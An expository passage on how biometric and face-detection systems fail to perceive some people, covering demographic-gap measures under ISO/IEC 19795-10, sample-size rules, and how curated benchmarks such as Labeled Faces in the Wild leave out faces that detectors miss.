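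A 2002 NIST report said that 2% of the fingers in an immigration database were too damaged to match, and elsewhere that 2% of people might not be easy to fingerprint. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, repeated the claim about people in 2003. *The Myth of Goats* (Hicklin, Watson and Ulery, 2005) pointed out that a bad print does not imply a bad finger, since anyone can give a poor print once. The only earlier study with repeated prints had 100 people, two of whom had worn their ridges away, which was consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 4.7%.

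Hicklin and colleagues took ten prints of each index finger from 6,000 people who had entered the United States at least ten times in six months. They called a comparison hard if its score was so low that at least 1% of comparisons between different people would score as high. About 6% of people had at least one hard comparison, but nobody had a finger that was hard every time, and the typical comparison was hard for at most 0.03% of people. They concluded that most hard prints resulted from problems during collection.

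Their figures for image quality are less reassuring. NIST's quality software rated about 3% of the prints as poor. If poor prints had occurred at random, 74% of people would have had none for a given finger, and practically nobody would have had ten out of ten. Instead, 85% had none, and about 0.1%, or six people, had ten out of ten. For right index fingers, the published distribution implies that after one poor print, another from the same finger was poor about 26% of the time, a correlation of roughly 0.24. Three prints chosen at random from one finger would all be poor for about 0.39% of people, some 160 times the share expected by chance. A beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation predicts that about one person in 6,000 would have ten poor prints, compared with the six observed, which is the weakness described above.

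Both results can be true because the matchers often succeeded with poor prints. A system that rejects poor prints before matching would therefore keep turning away the same few people, some of whom the matcher could have recognised. The problem is probably worse in other populations, because the study's subjects were mostly flight crews and business travellers, and it excluded amputees. Hicklin and colleagues expected more difficult prints among manual workers and older people.

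In *The Biometric Menagerie*, Yager and Dunstone (2010) added four types based on how a person scores against themselves and against others, and looked for them in face, fingerprint, iris, speech and typing data. As *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) summarises them, chameleons are easy to recognise and to imitate, doves are easy to recognise but hard to imitate, worms are hard to recognise but easy to imitate, and phantoms are hard to recognise and to imitate. Phantoms come closest to failure to perceive, because a nearly empty picture would also score low against everyone.

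These labels are unstable. Paone, Biswas and colleagues (2011), in *Difficult imaging covariates or difficult subjects?*, found "very weak consistency" in people's animal labels when conditions such as lighting and expression changed in images of their faces. Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, ran 12 tests on one collection of iris images and found that who counted as a goat or a wolf depended on the encoding method, code size and security settings. They compare a wolf to the numbers drawn in a lottery, which partly match many players' tickets by chance. Their objection is stronger against the labels than against the underlying differences, because a person can be consistently harder to recognise than average without falling on the same side of every cut-off.

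Nearly all this research starts from samples that a sensor captured and a matcher scored, so it leaves out people whose faces the software never finds. *Distribution-Free Statistical Methods for Biometric Performance Evaluation*, a set of slides, includes a correlation between one person's failures to acquire but treats failures to enrol as unrelated. Measurements of that correlation on live cameras are much rarer than studies of "goats", the people whom matchers often fail to recognise.

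### What "never" should mean

A person may fail every time on one device and pass on another. Only one of the kiosk volunteers failed on both systems, so a site with both would have photographed nearly everyone, at least on that day.

In the data that Hicklin and colleagues studied, switching fingers would have helped far more than switching software. About 0.6% of comparisons were hard for one matcher, 0.7% for another, and 0.4% for both, so switching from the first matcher to the second would have resolved only about a third of the first's hard cases. When the right index finger was hard to match, the left one was also hard only 13% of the time, although that is still well above the usual 0.7%.

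Finextra's *ID card trial exposes biometric failings* reports results from a British passport trial that recruited disabled people separately. Face verification worked for 69% of a sample matched to the general population and 48% of disabled participants, while fingerprint verification worked for 81% and 80% respectively. On that old equipment, a tester who checked only fingerprints would have missed the large gap in face verification. These percentages don't show how many disabled people failed both checks. If the same people took both, it could be anywhere from none to 20%, so testers have to record results person by person.

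Whether a person fails can also depend on the help they get. Mansfield and Wayman list factors that affect performance, including sensors at the wrong height for wheelchair users, crutches that make it hard to stand steady, and blindness, which makes it hard to line up with a camera. Staff can lower a camera or guide someone into position, but they can't make a fingerprint scanner work for someone who has no fingers. Mansfield and Wayman ask testers to decide in advance what help to give volunteers who fail to enrol. The same rule would suit later attempts, and testers could also record who needed help.

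A tester can ask each volunteer who fails to try again alone, then with help, and then on other equipment. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 40 never succeed alone on the device, 15 of those still fail with help, and 3 of those fail on every device available. The relevant figure for planning is 40 if the gate is unattended and 15 if it is staffed. The last 3 people need a route that does not use biometrics.

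## How can differences between groups be measured reliably?

A system may fail more often for one group because it handles that group badly, or by chance because few of the group's members took part in the test. The way testers sort people into groups can also create a gap or hide one. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, noted that no international standard covered the measurement of such gaps. ISO published one in October 2024, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (ISO/IEC 19795-10). It covers failures to enrol and to acquire, matching errors, and the time people need to get through the system. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

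### What the 2024 standard asks of testers

Testers must write a plan before they run the test. The plan names the groups, the rates to measure, how to express a gap and the size of gap that matters. It also sets the sample size and the accepted risks of reporting a gap that does not exist and of missing one that does. These choices largely decide how many volunteers the test needs. Suppose a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap between failure rates of 8% in one group and 4% in another. The usual approximation gives about 550 people per group. For 4% against 2%, it gives about 1,140 per group. Cook and colleagues had 624 volunteers in all, so their kiosk test could easily have missed a doubling of the failure rate in one of its smaller groups.

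Testers must also define the groups and link each volunteer to them. ISO advises recording group membership when the samples are collected rather than inferring it from the samples. If a lens distorts faces, for example, it affects both the matching result and any group label based on face width, so the two will appear to be related.

According to Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, the standard recommends one decision threshold for all groups. Many research papers instead choose the best threshold for each group, which makes a system look fairer than it would be in use. Linghu and colleagues strongly discourage this practice and report such figures only for comparison with older work. In *Fairness in Biometrics*, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) point out that a live system would have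 to classify people by group before choosing a threshold, and would sometimes get the group wrong. The same reasoning applies to quality checks and time limits. If a tester gives older volunteers thirty seconds and everyone else ten, the test does not measure how well older travellers would do at a gate that gives everyone ten seconds.

Reports must describe any difference between the test and the real setting, because it may change the size of the gap. The standard leaves it to regulators and buyers to limit how large a gap may be, so a vendor could conform to it and still publish a very large gap. It also gives no guidance on finding what causes a gap.

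### Four measures of the same gap

Suppose a kiosk fails to capture 2% of group A, 4% of group B, 4% of group C and 8% of group D, with 1,000 people in each group. The *difference* between the highest and lowest rates is 6 percentage points, and their *ratio* is 4.

For more than two groups, the standard adds two measures that use every group's rate. One divides the largest rate by the *geometric mean*, which is found by multiplying all n rates together and taking the nth root. Here the geometric mean is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 4 × 8, which is 4, so the measure is 8 divided by 4, or 2. A value of 1 means that all groups fail equally often.

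The other is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to describe inequality of income. It is based on the differences between all pairs of groups:

G = K/(K − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2K²ē)

Here K is the number of groups, eᵢ is the failure rate of group *i*, and ē is the average of the groups' rates. The six pairs of groups differ by 2, 2, 6, 0, 4 and 4 points, which add up to 18. The formula counts each pair twice, so its sum is 36. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 4.5, or 144, gives 0.25, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.33. The coefficient is 0 when all groups fail equally often and 1 when only one group has failures.

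Some papers leave out the factor K/(K − 1). Howard and colleagues include it because the coefficient otherwise comes out too low when there are few groups, and so do Linghu and colleagues. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) omits it, so its coefficient for four groups cannot exceed 0.75. The same kiosk would score 0.33 with the factor and 0.25 without it. All three papers apply their measures to matching errors, although the standard also has a clause on failures to enrol and acquire.

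Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) object that existing measures don't account for groups that fall between the best and the worst. For example, if the kiosk's failure rates for groups B and C both rose from 4% to 8%, the difference and the ratio would stay the same. The geometric-mean measure would fall from 2 to 1.4 and the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.23. These two measures would make the kiosk look fairer even though it had become worse for half of its users.

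### When a failure rate is close to zero

The measures can also rank the same two systems differently. In this table, kiosk P is the one described above, and P, Q and R each face four groups of 1,000 people.

| | Kiosk P | Kiosk Q | Kiosk R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates, groups A to D | 2%, 4%, 4%, 8% | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1.6% | 0%, 4%, 4%, 8% |
| Difference | 6 points | 1.5 points | 8 points |
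| Ratio | 4 | 16 | undefined |
| Largest rate over geometric mean | 2 | 8 | undefined |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Kiosk Q fails less often than P for every group, but it scores better only when the gap between groups is measured as a difference. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST faced this problem in 2022. It wanted a measure that would not rank an accurate algorithm with one near-zero rate below one that was worse for everybody. NIST found no perfect measure, and its leading candidate was the largest rate divided by the geometric mean.

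Kiosk R is the same as P except that nobody in group A failed. No group is worse off, yet the difference and the Gini coefficient both rise. The ratio is undefined because it divides by zero. The geometric-mean measure is also undefined, because the geometric mean of any set of numbers that includes a zero is zero. As a rate approaches zero, though, the geometric-mean measure rises more slowly than the ratio. If group A's rate were 0.1%, the ratio would be 80 and the geometric-mean measure 4.2.

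Öztürk and colleagues asked language models that accept images to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, and compared false match rates between four ethnic groups. On one benchmark, at the strictest setting, both the ratio and the geometric-mean measure were infinite for all five models with a result, because at least one group had a false match rate of zero. Vemury and Howard (2022) had listed zero rates as an outstanding question in the draft standard two years before it came out, in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*.

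One remedy is to replace the zero with a small number. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) uses 1.5 divided by the number of people in the group. With 1,000 people in group A, 0% becomes 0.15% and kiosk R's ratio is 53. With 100 people, 0% becomes 1.5% and the ratio is 5.3. The measured rates are the same in both cases, so the tenfold change in the ratio comes entirely from the size of the group.

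Howard and colleagues prefer the Gini coefficient, partly because testers can still calculate it when a group has no errors. They wrote the criteria for judging the measures and also proposed the Gini-based measure that met them all, but the point about zero errors is simple arithmetic. They also note that merging groups can lower the coefficient. If a tester combined groups A and D of kiosk P into one group with a 5% failure rate, the coefficient would drop from 0.33 to 0.08 and the difference from 6 points to 1. "Other" categories, such as the one in the kiosk study, can hide gaps this way.

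A system can also score well by failing often in every group. In the study by Öztürk and colleagues, the model with the lowest Gini coefficient on one benchmark was wrong about 49% of the time, which is close to guessing. Testers should therefore publish each group's failure rate, number of people and number of failures beside any summary measure. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* comes close to this by listing the best and worst group rates next to the ratio, the geometric-mean measure and the Gini coefficient. For failures to perceive, the difference between group rates is the easiest measure to act on, because it shows how many more people are affected. At kiosk P, 60 more people per 1,000 need a fallback in group D than in group A. A large ratio between two tiny rates may still help an engineer find a defect, if the rates are based on more than one or two failures.

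### Deciding who belongs to which group

Testers can ask people which group they belong to, have somebody else judge, or measure a physical trait. Self-report is the natural choice for race and ethnicity. ISO's *A study of the differential impact of demographic factors* (2021) treats the two terms as interchangeable and defines both as a social identity that a person reported or somebody else assigned, which may or may not correspond to genetic features. Self-report suits questions about discrimination, because discrimination follows social categories. However, people who choose the same category can look very different on camera.

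Judging group membership from photographs takes little effort and is often the only option for an existing collection, but it tends to break the rule against inferring groups from the biometric sample. The Louisville researchers had this problem when they judged skin tone from the exam software's pictures. Labels assigned at another time by people not involved in the test avoid this, but they have their own errors. In the police photographs that Howard and colleagues used, law enforcement officers had assigned the demographic labels.

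An instrument reading of skin lightness does not depend on the camera under test or on anyone's opinion. It is also a *continuous variable*, which can take any value in a range, while a *categorical variable* such as ethnicity can take only a limited number of values. Testers often cut continuous variables into bands, which discards information and lets the choice of boundaries influence the result. Cook and colleagues avoided this by estimating how the chance of failure changes along the whole scale. Kabbani and colleagues describe skin tone as a recently proposed alternative to race categories. Neither fully replaces the other, so testers should record both when they can.

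When traits occur together, a gap caused by one can appear to come from another. Suppose 20% of younger people and 60% of older people wear glasses, and a camera fails with 12% of people who wear glasses and 2% of those who do not, whatever their age. It will then fail with 4% of younger people and 8% of older people, although age itself has no effect. A regression that includes both traits would attribute the gap to glasses. The kiosk study used a regression to separate the effects of glasses, age and skin lightness.

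Both results are useful because the engineer needs to know that glasses cause the failures, and the operator needs to know that older people will be turned away twice as often. Reporting only the adjusted result would hide the age gap that older travellers would still experience. If nearly every older volunteer wore glasses, neither regression nor any other calculation could separate the two effects, and the tester would have to recruit older people without glasses or ask the volunteers to take them off.

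Schuckers and colleagues analysed police photographs of 13,160 people with a face recognition model. The model wrongly rejected 5.7% of comparisons for women and 2.5% for men, and 5.3% for White people and 2.4% for Black people. Chance alone would plausibly put a group's rate between 2.0% and 3.9%, so the rates for women and for White people were both above that range. But if women made up a larger share of the White people in the collection than of the Black people, the difference between the sexes would explain part of the difference between the races. The method accounts for people belonging to several groups when it calculates the range, but it does not separate the effect of one group from another.

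The standard discusses sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language. It names several other influences as relevant without discussing them explicitly:

- temporary states and behaviour, such as eyewear, masks, makeup, clothing, hairstyles, intoxication and closed eyes
- diseases and injuries, such as cataracts, stroke, cleft lip, missing fingers and Apert's syndrome (a rare condition that affects the shape of the skull and face)
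- disabilities, with no examples.

This omission matters more for failures to perceive than for matching errors. Glasses and head coverings were two of the four traits that predicted failure at the live kiosk, and some disabilities make capture impossible. ISO's 2021 study had also excluded disease, injury and the effects of religious and cultural norms. Testers can apply the standard's methods to these traits, but a vendor who tests only the variables the standard discusses will learn nothing about them.

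### How many people a test needs

The 3/*n* rule for tests without errors, also called the rule of 3, comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent people all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large groups, this is close to 3/*n*. For small ones, 3/*n* is too high, and testers should use the exact formula.

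| People tested, no failures | Rule of 3 | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

If five people with a rare condition all get through, the true failure rate for people with that condition could still be as high as about 45%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. With a two-sided 95% interval, the upper limit is 52%. If one of the five fails, the two-sided interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

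Small tests are much better at showing that a system does not work than that it does. If the system fails for all five people tested, the same reasoning puts the true failure rate at 55% or more, which is enough for an operator to conclude that the system needs a fallback.

When failures do occur, testers can use the rule of 30, which Mansfield and Wayman take from George Doddington, who led the "goats" study. Under this rule, a test must contain at least 30 failures to give 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured rate. This takes about 1,500 people at a true rate of 2%, and 30,000 at 0.1%. Coming within 10% at the same confidence takes 260 failures. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) gives a similar rule for 95% confidence, which works out at about 370 failures. The rule applies to each group separately, so a test with 30 failures in total may provide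 very little information about any one group.

Mansfield and Wayman call both rules over-optimistic because they assume independent results, and repeated tries by the same person are not independent. Comparing more groups also widens the margin needed to allow for chance. In simulations by Schuckers and colleagues with 400 people, ten tries each and a 2.5% error rate, the margin was 1.8 points for three groups and 3.0 points for six. With six groups, even a group with twice the average error rate would have been within the margin. Expressed as a ratio, the margin for six groups averaged 290, which is too large to be useful in a test of that size. With 1,200 people, it fell to 2.5.

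The choice of statistical method also matters for small groups. Many testers use the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples at random from the test results and measures how much the failure rate varies between them. But if all five people in a group succeeded, every new sample will contain only successes, and the method will give an interval from 0% to 0%. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) finds that bootstrap intervals for the false reject rate are too narrow when the rate is near zero. The Wilson interval was reliable in its tests when adjusted for links between results. For five people without a failure, the ordinary Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%.

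### Reaching people with rare conditions

Recruiting at random cannot solve this problem. Showing a failure rate below 1% for people with a condition requires testing 300 of them. If the condition affects one person in 1,000, a tester would need about 300,000 random volunteers to find that many.

*Oversampling* means recruiting a small group in greater proportion than its share of the population. Mansfield and Wayman suggest selecting unevenly from volunteers if that prevents a test from under-representing known problem cases. The overall failure rate then needs correcting. Suppose a test has 800 people without a mobility impairment, of whom 4% fail, and 200 wheelchair users, of whom 30% fail. The raw failure rate is 9.2%. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the people who will use the system, the correct estimate is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 30%, or 4.5%. Oversampling works well for groups that a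 tester can reach in the hundreds, and it should be the default for them.

For rarer conditions, testers can *pool* several into one group. If five people with each of ten conditions all get through, the 50 successes put the average failure rate below 5.8%. That limit applies only to the average, so the result does not rule out a failure rate of 45% for one condition and zero for the other nine, which averages 4.5%. Pooling makes more sense when the conditions interfere with the system in the same way. For example, a test of a blink check could combine everyone who cannot close their eyes, whatever the medical reason. Testers can also pool results from several sites if the sites use the same equipment and settings.

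Testers can also recruit disabled people separately, as the British passport trial did. Organisations of disabled people can help find volunteers and decide which obstacles to test. These volunteers may not be typical of everyone with their condition, so the measured rate is a rough guide, but the test can still reveal obstacles that nobody anticipated.

A single case can be enough to show that a system shuts some people out when the cause is obvious, as it was when Pragya Prasun could not pass a blink test. But it cannot show how many people have the same problem, or whether a failure with no obvious cause would happen again. It therefore makes sense to start with case studies and small targeted tests to find out who is shut out, then use larger tests to estimate how often a system fails with groups it usually handles.

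All of these methods require sensitive data. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues (2021) surveyed 27 experts for *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* and found general agreement that measuring demographic gaps reliably takes large collections of data. They also warn that many privacy laws treat biometric data as highly sensitive, especially when it comes with demographic details, and that volunteers should understand how testers will use their data and be able to withdraw consent. They suggest using artificially generated faces instead, but add that nobody yet knows whether these represent real use well enough. Generated faces are a poor substitute for real ones when measuring failures to perceive people, because no camera has to capture a real person.

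A test of capture failures can collect less data than a test of matching. The tester needs to know only which group a person belongs to and whether the system obtained a usable sample, and can then delete the picture. After that, nobody can trace the cause of a failure, as Cook and colleagues did by running other face detectors on stored photographs. Deleting pictures also does not fully protect people with rare conditions. A published table that lists one failure among five people with a named condition, at a named site, may let an acquaintance work out who they are. Testers can publish such results in broader categories and give the detailed figures only to the vendor and the regulator, but then nobody else can see which people the system failed.

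## Why do standard benchmarks miss these failures?

Most published accuracy figures for face recognition come from benchmarks, fixed sets of images that anyone can use to test an algorithm. If a benchmark leaves out the people a system fails to perceive, the gap won't appear in the results, even with large samples and careful grouping. Several ordinary steps in building and scoring a benchmark exclude these people.

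### Faces that a detector chose

The best-known example is *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a collection released in 2007 for testing whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues built it by running OpenCV's Haar cascade face detector on news photographs from the web and keeping 13,233 of the faces it found, belonging to 5,749 people. They used the same model file that Cook and colleagues later tested on kiosk photographs.

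An operator deleted detections that were not faces, but nobody searched the photographs for faces that the detector had missed, so those faces stayed out of the collection. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the collection had few faces seen from the side, above or below.

They chose this design deliberately, because recognition software usually receives its images from a detector and they wanted a collection that resembled a detector's output. In a shorter paper, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) went further and wrote that results on the collection generalise "by construction" to an end-to-end system. That is true at most for faces that the detector finds. A complete system also fails everyone the detector misses, and the collection contains none of those people.

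Researchers made rapid progress on the faces that remained. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a later survey by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, counts more than 50 papers that improved on the benchmark in some respect, with accuracy on parts of it approaching 100%. *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (Klare, Klein and colleagues, 2015) describes the state of the art as roughly 99% accuracy on faces that a common detector can find, and "unknown accuracy on other faces".

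Klare and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, IJB-A, made of images and videos of 500 people. At least five online workers drew boxes around the faces in each image, and an analyst checked the results. The collection has 67,183 faces, about 80% of them from video frames, and includes heads turned fully to the side. They ran three detectors on it, including one that the US government had developed.

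| Detector | Faces found, at one false detection per 10 images | Faces found, at one per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Dlib | 49.7% | 16.5% |
| Government detector | 76.5% | 25.9% |

At the more lenient setting, even a perfect matcher would have recognised at most 37% of these faces if it relied on the Haar cascade to detect them. Recognition was also much harder than on the older benchmark. At a false accept rate of 1%, a government algorithm that was competitive with the best published ones accepted only 40.6% of true matches. The 99% figure came from different software, so the drop is not entirely due to the images.

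Hand labelling has limits too. Klare and colleagues removed faces smaller than 36 pixels because they contained too little information to identify anyone. That is reasonable for testing recognition, but it means the benchmark still does not count distant people the detector misses.

The same selection can affect whole bodies. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes the labelling process for Google's Open Images, a large collection of photographs. An image classifier first proposes labels, and annotators draw boxes only for labels confirmed as present. If the classifier does not propose a label, it is unknown whether that label applies to the image. A person the classifier overlooked may therefore never get a box.

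### Easy pictures, willing volunteers and empty cells

Photographs taken in controlled conditions leave out hard cases even when nobody discards any images. The Haar cascade detected almost every volunteer in the controlled enrolment photographs but missed many of the same people at the kiosk. Cook and colleagues suggest that earlier tests may also have overlooked the problem because most of the people tested may have had light skin, which would have kept the overall failure rate low. They also think developers probably train detectors on benchmark images, which would inflate the scores.

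Testers sometimes aim for moderate difficulty. Mansfield and Wayman suggest a "Three Bears" rule, under which the images should be neither too hard nor too easy for the algorithms under test. The rule makes sense for ranking algorithms, because a test that all of them pass or all of them fail does not show which is better. But it ties the difficulty of the test to what current algorithms can do, and images that every algorithm fails on add nothing to the ranking.

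Tests that rely on volunteers miss some of the people who will encounter the system. Mansfield and Wayman think that those who object most strongly to biometrics are unlikely to sign up. Someone who would refuse to uncover their head for a camera may not take part in the test, but may still arrive at a gate where the system is used.

Cases can also disappear during scoring. When software returns no score for an image, the results file has an empty cell. Common data-analysis tools skip empty cells by default when computing an average, so a programmer can drop people without deciding to. Empty or unreadable answers can vanish from tests of language models in the same way. Klare and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the lowest possible score to every comparison with an image that failed to enrol, which many of their images did because only one eye was visible.

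### When the missing cases are the hard ones

Missing data do little harm if the losses are random. If a faulty disk destroys a random fifth of the pictures in a test, the rest still give an unbiased, though less precise, estimate of the error rate. Statisticians call such data *missing completely at random*.

Suppose instead that the faulty disk was at a single airport with poor lighting. The surviving pictures make the system look too good, but the tester knows which airport each picture came from and can give the remaining pictures from that airport more weight. When losses depend only on things the tester recorded, the data are, confusingly, called *missing at random*.

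Data are *missing not at random* if the cases most likely to fail are also the most likely to be missing, even after adjusting for the recorded data. Face detectors tend to cause this kind of loss because a turned head, a scarf or deep shadow makes a face harder both to find and to match.

Let *Y* be 1 if the matcher would wrongly reject a person's picture when given the face, and 0 otherwise. Let *R* be 1 if the picture reaches the matcher, and 0 otherwise. Let *X* be everything the tester recorded about the person and the setting.

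- Missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same for everyone.
- Missing at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).
- Missing not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on *Y*.

Now let *m* be the share of pictures that go missing, *e* the error rate on those that remain, and *e₀* the error rate the matcher would have had on the missing ones. The matcher's error rate on everybody is (1 − m)e + m·e₀. Subtracting *e* gives the amount by which the benchmark understates it:

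bias = m × (e₀ − e)

The bias is zero if nothing is missing, or if the missing pictures were no harder than the rest. The tester can measure *e* and may know *m*, but the benchmark contains no information about *e₀*.

Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are hard cases. The matcher wrongly rejects hard cases 50% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time, and the detector drops every hard case.

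| | People | Wrong rejections if the matcher saw everyone | Failures when the detector drops every hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 108 (10.8%) | 208 (20.8%) |

The benchmark contains only the 800 easy cases, so the measured error rate is 8 in 800, or 1%. The matcher's true error rate is 10.8%, and the formula gives the 9.8-point difference as a bias of 0.2 × (50% − 1%). The end-to-end failure rate is even higher, at 20.8%, because the matcher would have recognised half of the people the detector dropped.

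Suppose another group has the same mix of hard and easy cases, but the detector finds all of their faces. Their benchmark error rate and end-to-end failure rate are both 10.8%. The group whose faces the detector drops has less than a tenth of this error rate on the benchmark, even though the system fails its members almost twice as often at the gate.

The same arithmetic can lead a buyer who looks only at matching errors to reject a better system. If the operator replaced the detector with one that found everybody, the first group's measured matching error would rise from 1% to 10.8%, but its end-to-end failure rate would fall from 20.8% to 10.8%.

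Real detectors do not drop every hard case. If this one dropped half of them, the benchmark error rate would be 6.4% and the end-to-end rate 15.8%. The bias would be smaller, but the benchmark would still report less than half the end-to-end error rate.

### Benchmarks relabelled by group

For *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* (2022), Yang, Gupta and colleagues needed a dataset with demographic labels to test face detectors. Existing datasets were unsuitable because their makers had typically run a detector first to obtain candidate images. The team instead used WIDER FACE, a face detection benchmark with 393,703 marked faces, many of them small, blurred or partly hidden. They paid for labels on 37,000 of these faces, with three annotators judging each person's apparent gender, age and skin tone.

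In tests, two versions of RetinaFace, a neural-network detector, had lower detection rates for people with darker skin. The standard deviation between skin-tone groups was 1.31 percentage points for the smaller version, which is built on a network often used in phones, and 0.96 for the larger one. Giving rare groups more weight in training cut the smaller version's standard deviation between skin-tone groups to 0.98 points, but its standard deviation between age groups rose from 1.54 to 1.69.

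Yang and colleagues counted a face as detected only if the software's box overlapped the true one closely enough. The detection rates of 65% and 71% are averages over ten definitions of "enough", some very strict. A face that the detector found but outlined badly could therefore count as missed, so these rates are not the share of faces found.

Most datasets for testing software that processes detected faces contain only faces that some detector had already found, so they can't be used to measure the effect of missed faces. One study of how detector bias affects such software measured the effect of badly placed face boxes instead, which made a program that classifies facial attributes less accurate.

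Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled faces from the same benchmark by perceived ethnicity and sex. A detector they trained on these images did worst on Black faces. When they left Black faces out of the training data, it found 83.5% of the Black faces and 90.0% of the White faces in the test set. When they left out Asian faces instead, the figures were 85.7% and 89.5%.

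Before labelling, Moussi and colleagues removed every image that contained even one extremely blurred, hidden or tiny face. They also dropped any image with a face that their single annotator could not classify. The first step was reasonable, because a gap between groups might otherwise reflect only that one group's pictures happened to be blurrier. But if cameras take worse pictures of one group, as the DHS rallies suggest, removing the worst pictures also removes part of the gap that people in this group experience. Moussi and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. Their paper reports 16,256 images, but its breakdown by group adds up to the same number, so these are probably faces. If so, the dataset contains about 4% of the faces in WIDER FACE, partly because the labels for half of that benchmark are not public.

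*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* has no record of where the faces are in its images. It compares each detector's output on 66,662 clean images with its output on 75 corrupted versions of each, made for example by adding blur or snow, and treats the clean output as the correct answer. This isolates the effect of the corruption, as intended. But a face that the detector misses in the clean image cannot count as missed in the corrupted one, and if the detector finds it only in the corrupted version, that counts as a false alarm.

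Suppose a detector finds 98% of light-skinned faces and 80% of dark-skinned faces in clean images, and corruption makes it miss a tenth of the faces it had found in each group. This method would score the two groups as equal, although the detector now finds 88% of one and 72% of the other. The study's finding that every detector did worse on darker skin therefore describes sensitivity to corruption and does not measure any gap in clean images.

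Yang and colleagues criticised an earlier version of that study for using faces that a detector had already selected. The objection does not apply to every one of the study's four datasets, since one consists of frames from videos of actors.

### How wrong could the figure be?

If testers know how many people are missing from a test, they can put bounds on the matcher's error rate without knowing anything else about those people. Suppose a test has *N* people, of whom *M* are missing, and the matcher makes *E* errors on the rest. Its error rate on all *N* people is then between E/N, if it would have recognised all the missing people, and (E + M)/N, if it would have rejected them all.

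For the group in the worked example, the range runs from 0.8% to 20.8%, and the usual benchmark figure of 1% is close to the bottom. For the group whose faces the detector always found, the range is a single number, 10.8%. Since 10.8% lies within the first group's range, a careful tester would correctly conclude that the data do not show which group the matcher handles better, as it handles them equally well.

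The gap between the best and worst cases equals the share of people missing, so a small share can matter when the matcher is accurate. If 1% of people are missing and the matcher wrongly rejects 0.1% of everyone, the worst case is 1.1%, eleven times the best case of 0.1%.

For a traveller, the worst case, (E + M)/N, is the actual end-to-end failure rate, because a missed face is a failure whatever the matcher would have done with it. The range is useful for judging the matcher alone, for example when deciding whether to replace the detector and keep the rest of the system.

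Testers who still have the rejected pictures can narrow the range of 0.8% to 20.8%. They could draw 50 of the 200 at random, mark the faces by hand and run the matcher on them. If the matcher wrongly rejected 24 of the 50, or 48%, the estimate for the whole group would be 0.8% + 0.2 × 48%, or 10.4%. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate would probably be between about 8% and 13%.

Calculating the range requires a count of the faces that the detector missed. Huang and colleagues did not count these faces as part of building their collection, so anyone who wanted the number would have to search the original news photographs by hand.

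### The case for curated benchmarks

Curated benchmarks have advantages over live tests. Anyone can repeat a test on stored images, but a test with volunteers is repeatable only as far as the testers can control the conditions, as Mansfield and Wayman point out. A fixed set of faces also lets researchers work on matching without building a detector. If every team used its own detector, nobody could tell whether a better result came from the matcher or from the faces it received.

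Mansfield and Wayman describe a conflict between *internal validity*, meaning that only the factor under study causes the differences in results, and *external validity*, meaning that the results hold in the real application. They also warn that stored images can favour some products over others.

A benchmark can isolate the matcher and still include the faces that detectors miss. Klare and colleagues did this by supplying hand-marked face positions, so that work on recognition could proceed "without being blocked by parallel research in face detection". Their benchmark isolates the matcher as well as the older one did, but building it was laborious, taking 1,501,267 manual annotations to cover 500 people.

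A benchmark that includes only faces found by one detector may not reliably rank matchers for use with a better detector. Suppose matcher P wrongly rejects 0.5% of easy faces and 60% of hard ones, while matcher Q rejects 1% and 30%. On a benchmark without hard faces, P makes half as many errors as Q. If a new detector finds every face and 20% of them are hard, P wrongly rejects 12.4% of people and Q 6.8%.

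## How is failure to perceive measured in systems that detect people on roads and in images?

Unlike the face benchmarks, tests of software that detects whole people, such as pedestrians in front of a car, include missed people in the error rate. Human labellers draw a box around each person in a set of images, and testers count anyone the detector did not find as a false negative. But one error rate covers thousands of people, so a few whom the detector never finds barely change it. On the road, the detector's output contains nothing about the people it missed.

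### How testers score a detector

A person detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Testers discard the boxes below a chosen threshold and compare the rest with the labelled boxes. They measure overlap as *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An overlap above 50% usually counts as a match. The *miss rate* is the fraction of labelled people without a match. Any remaining detector box without a match is a false alarm.

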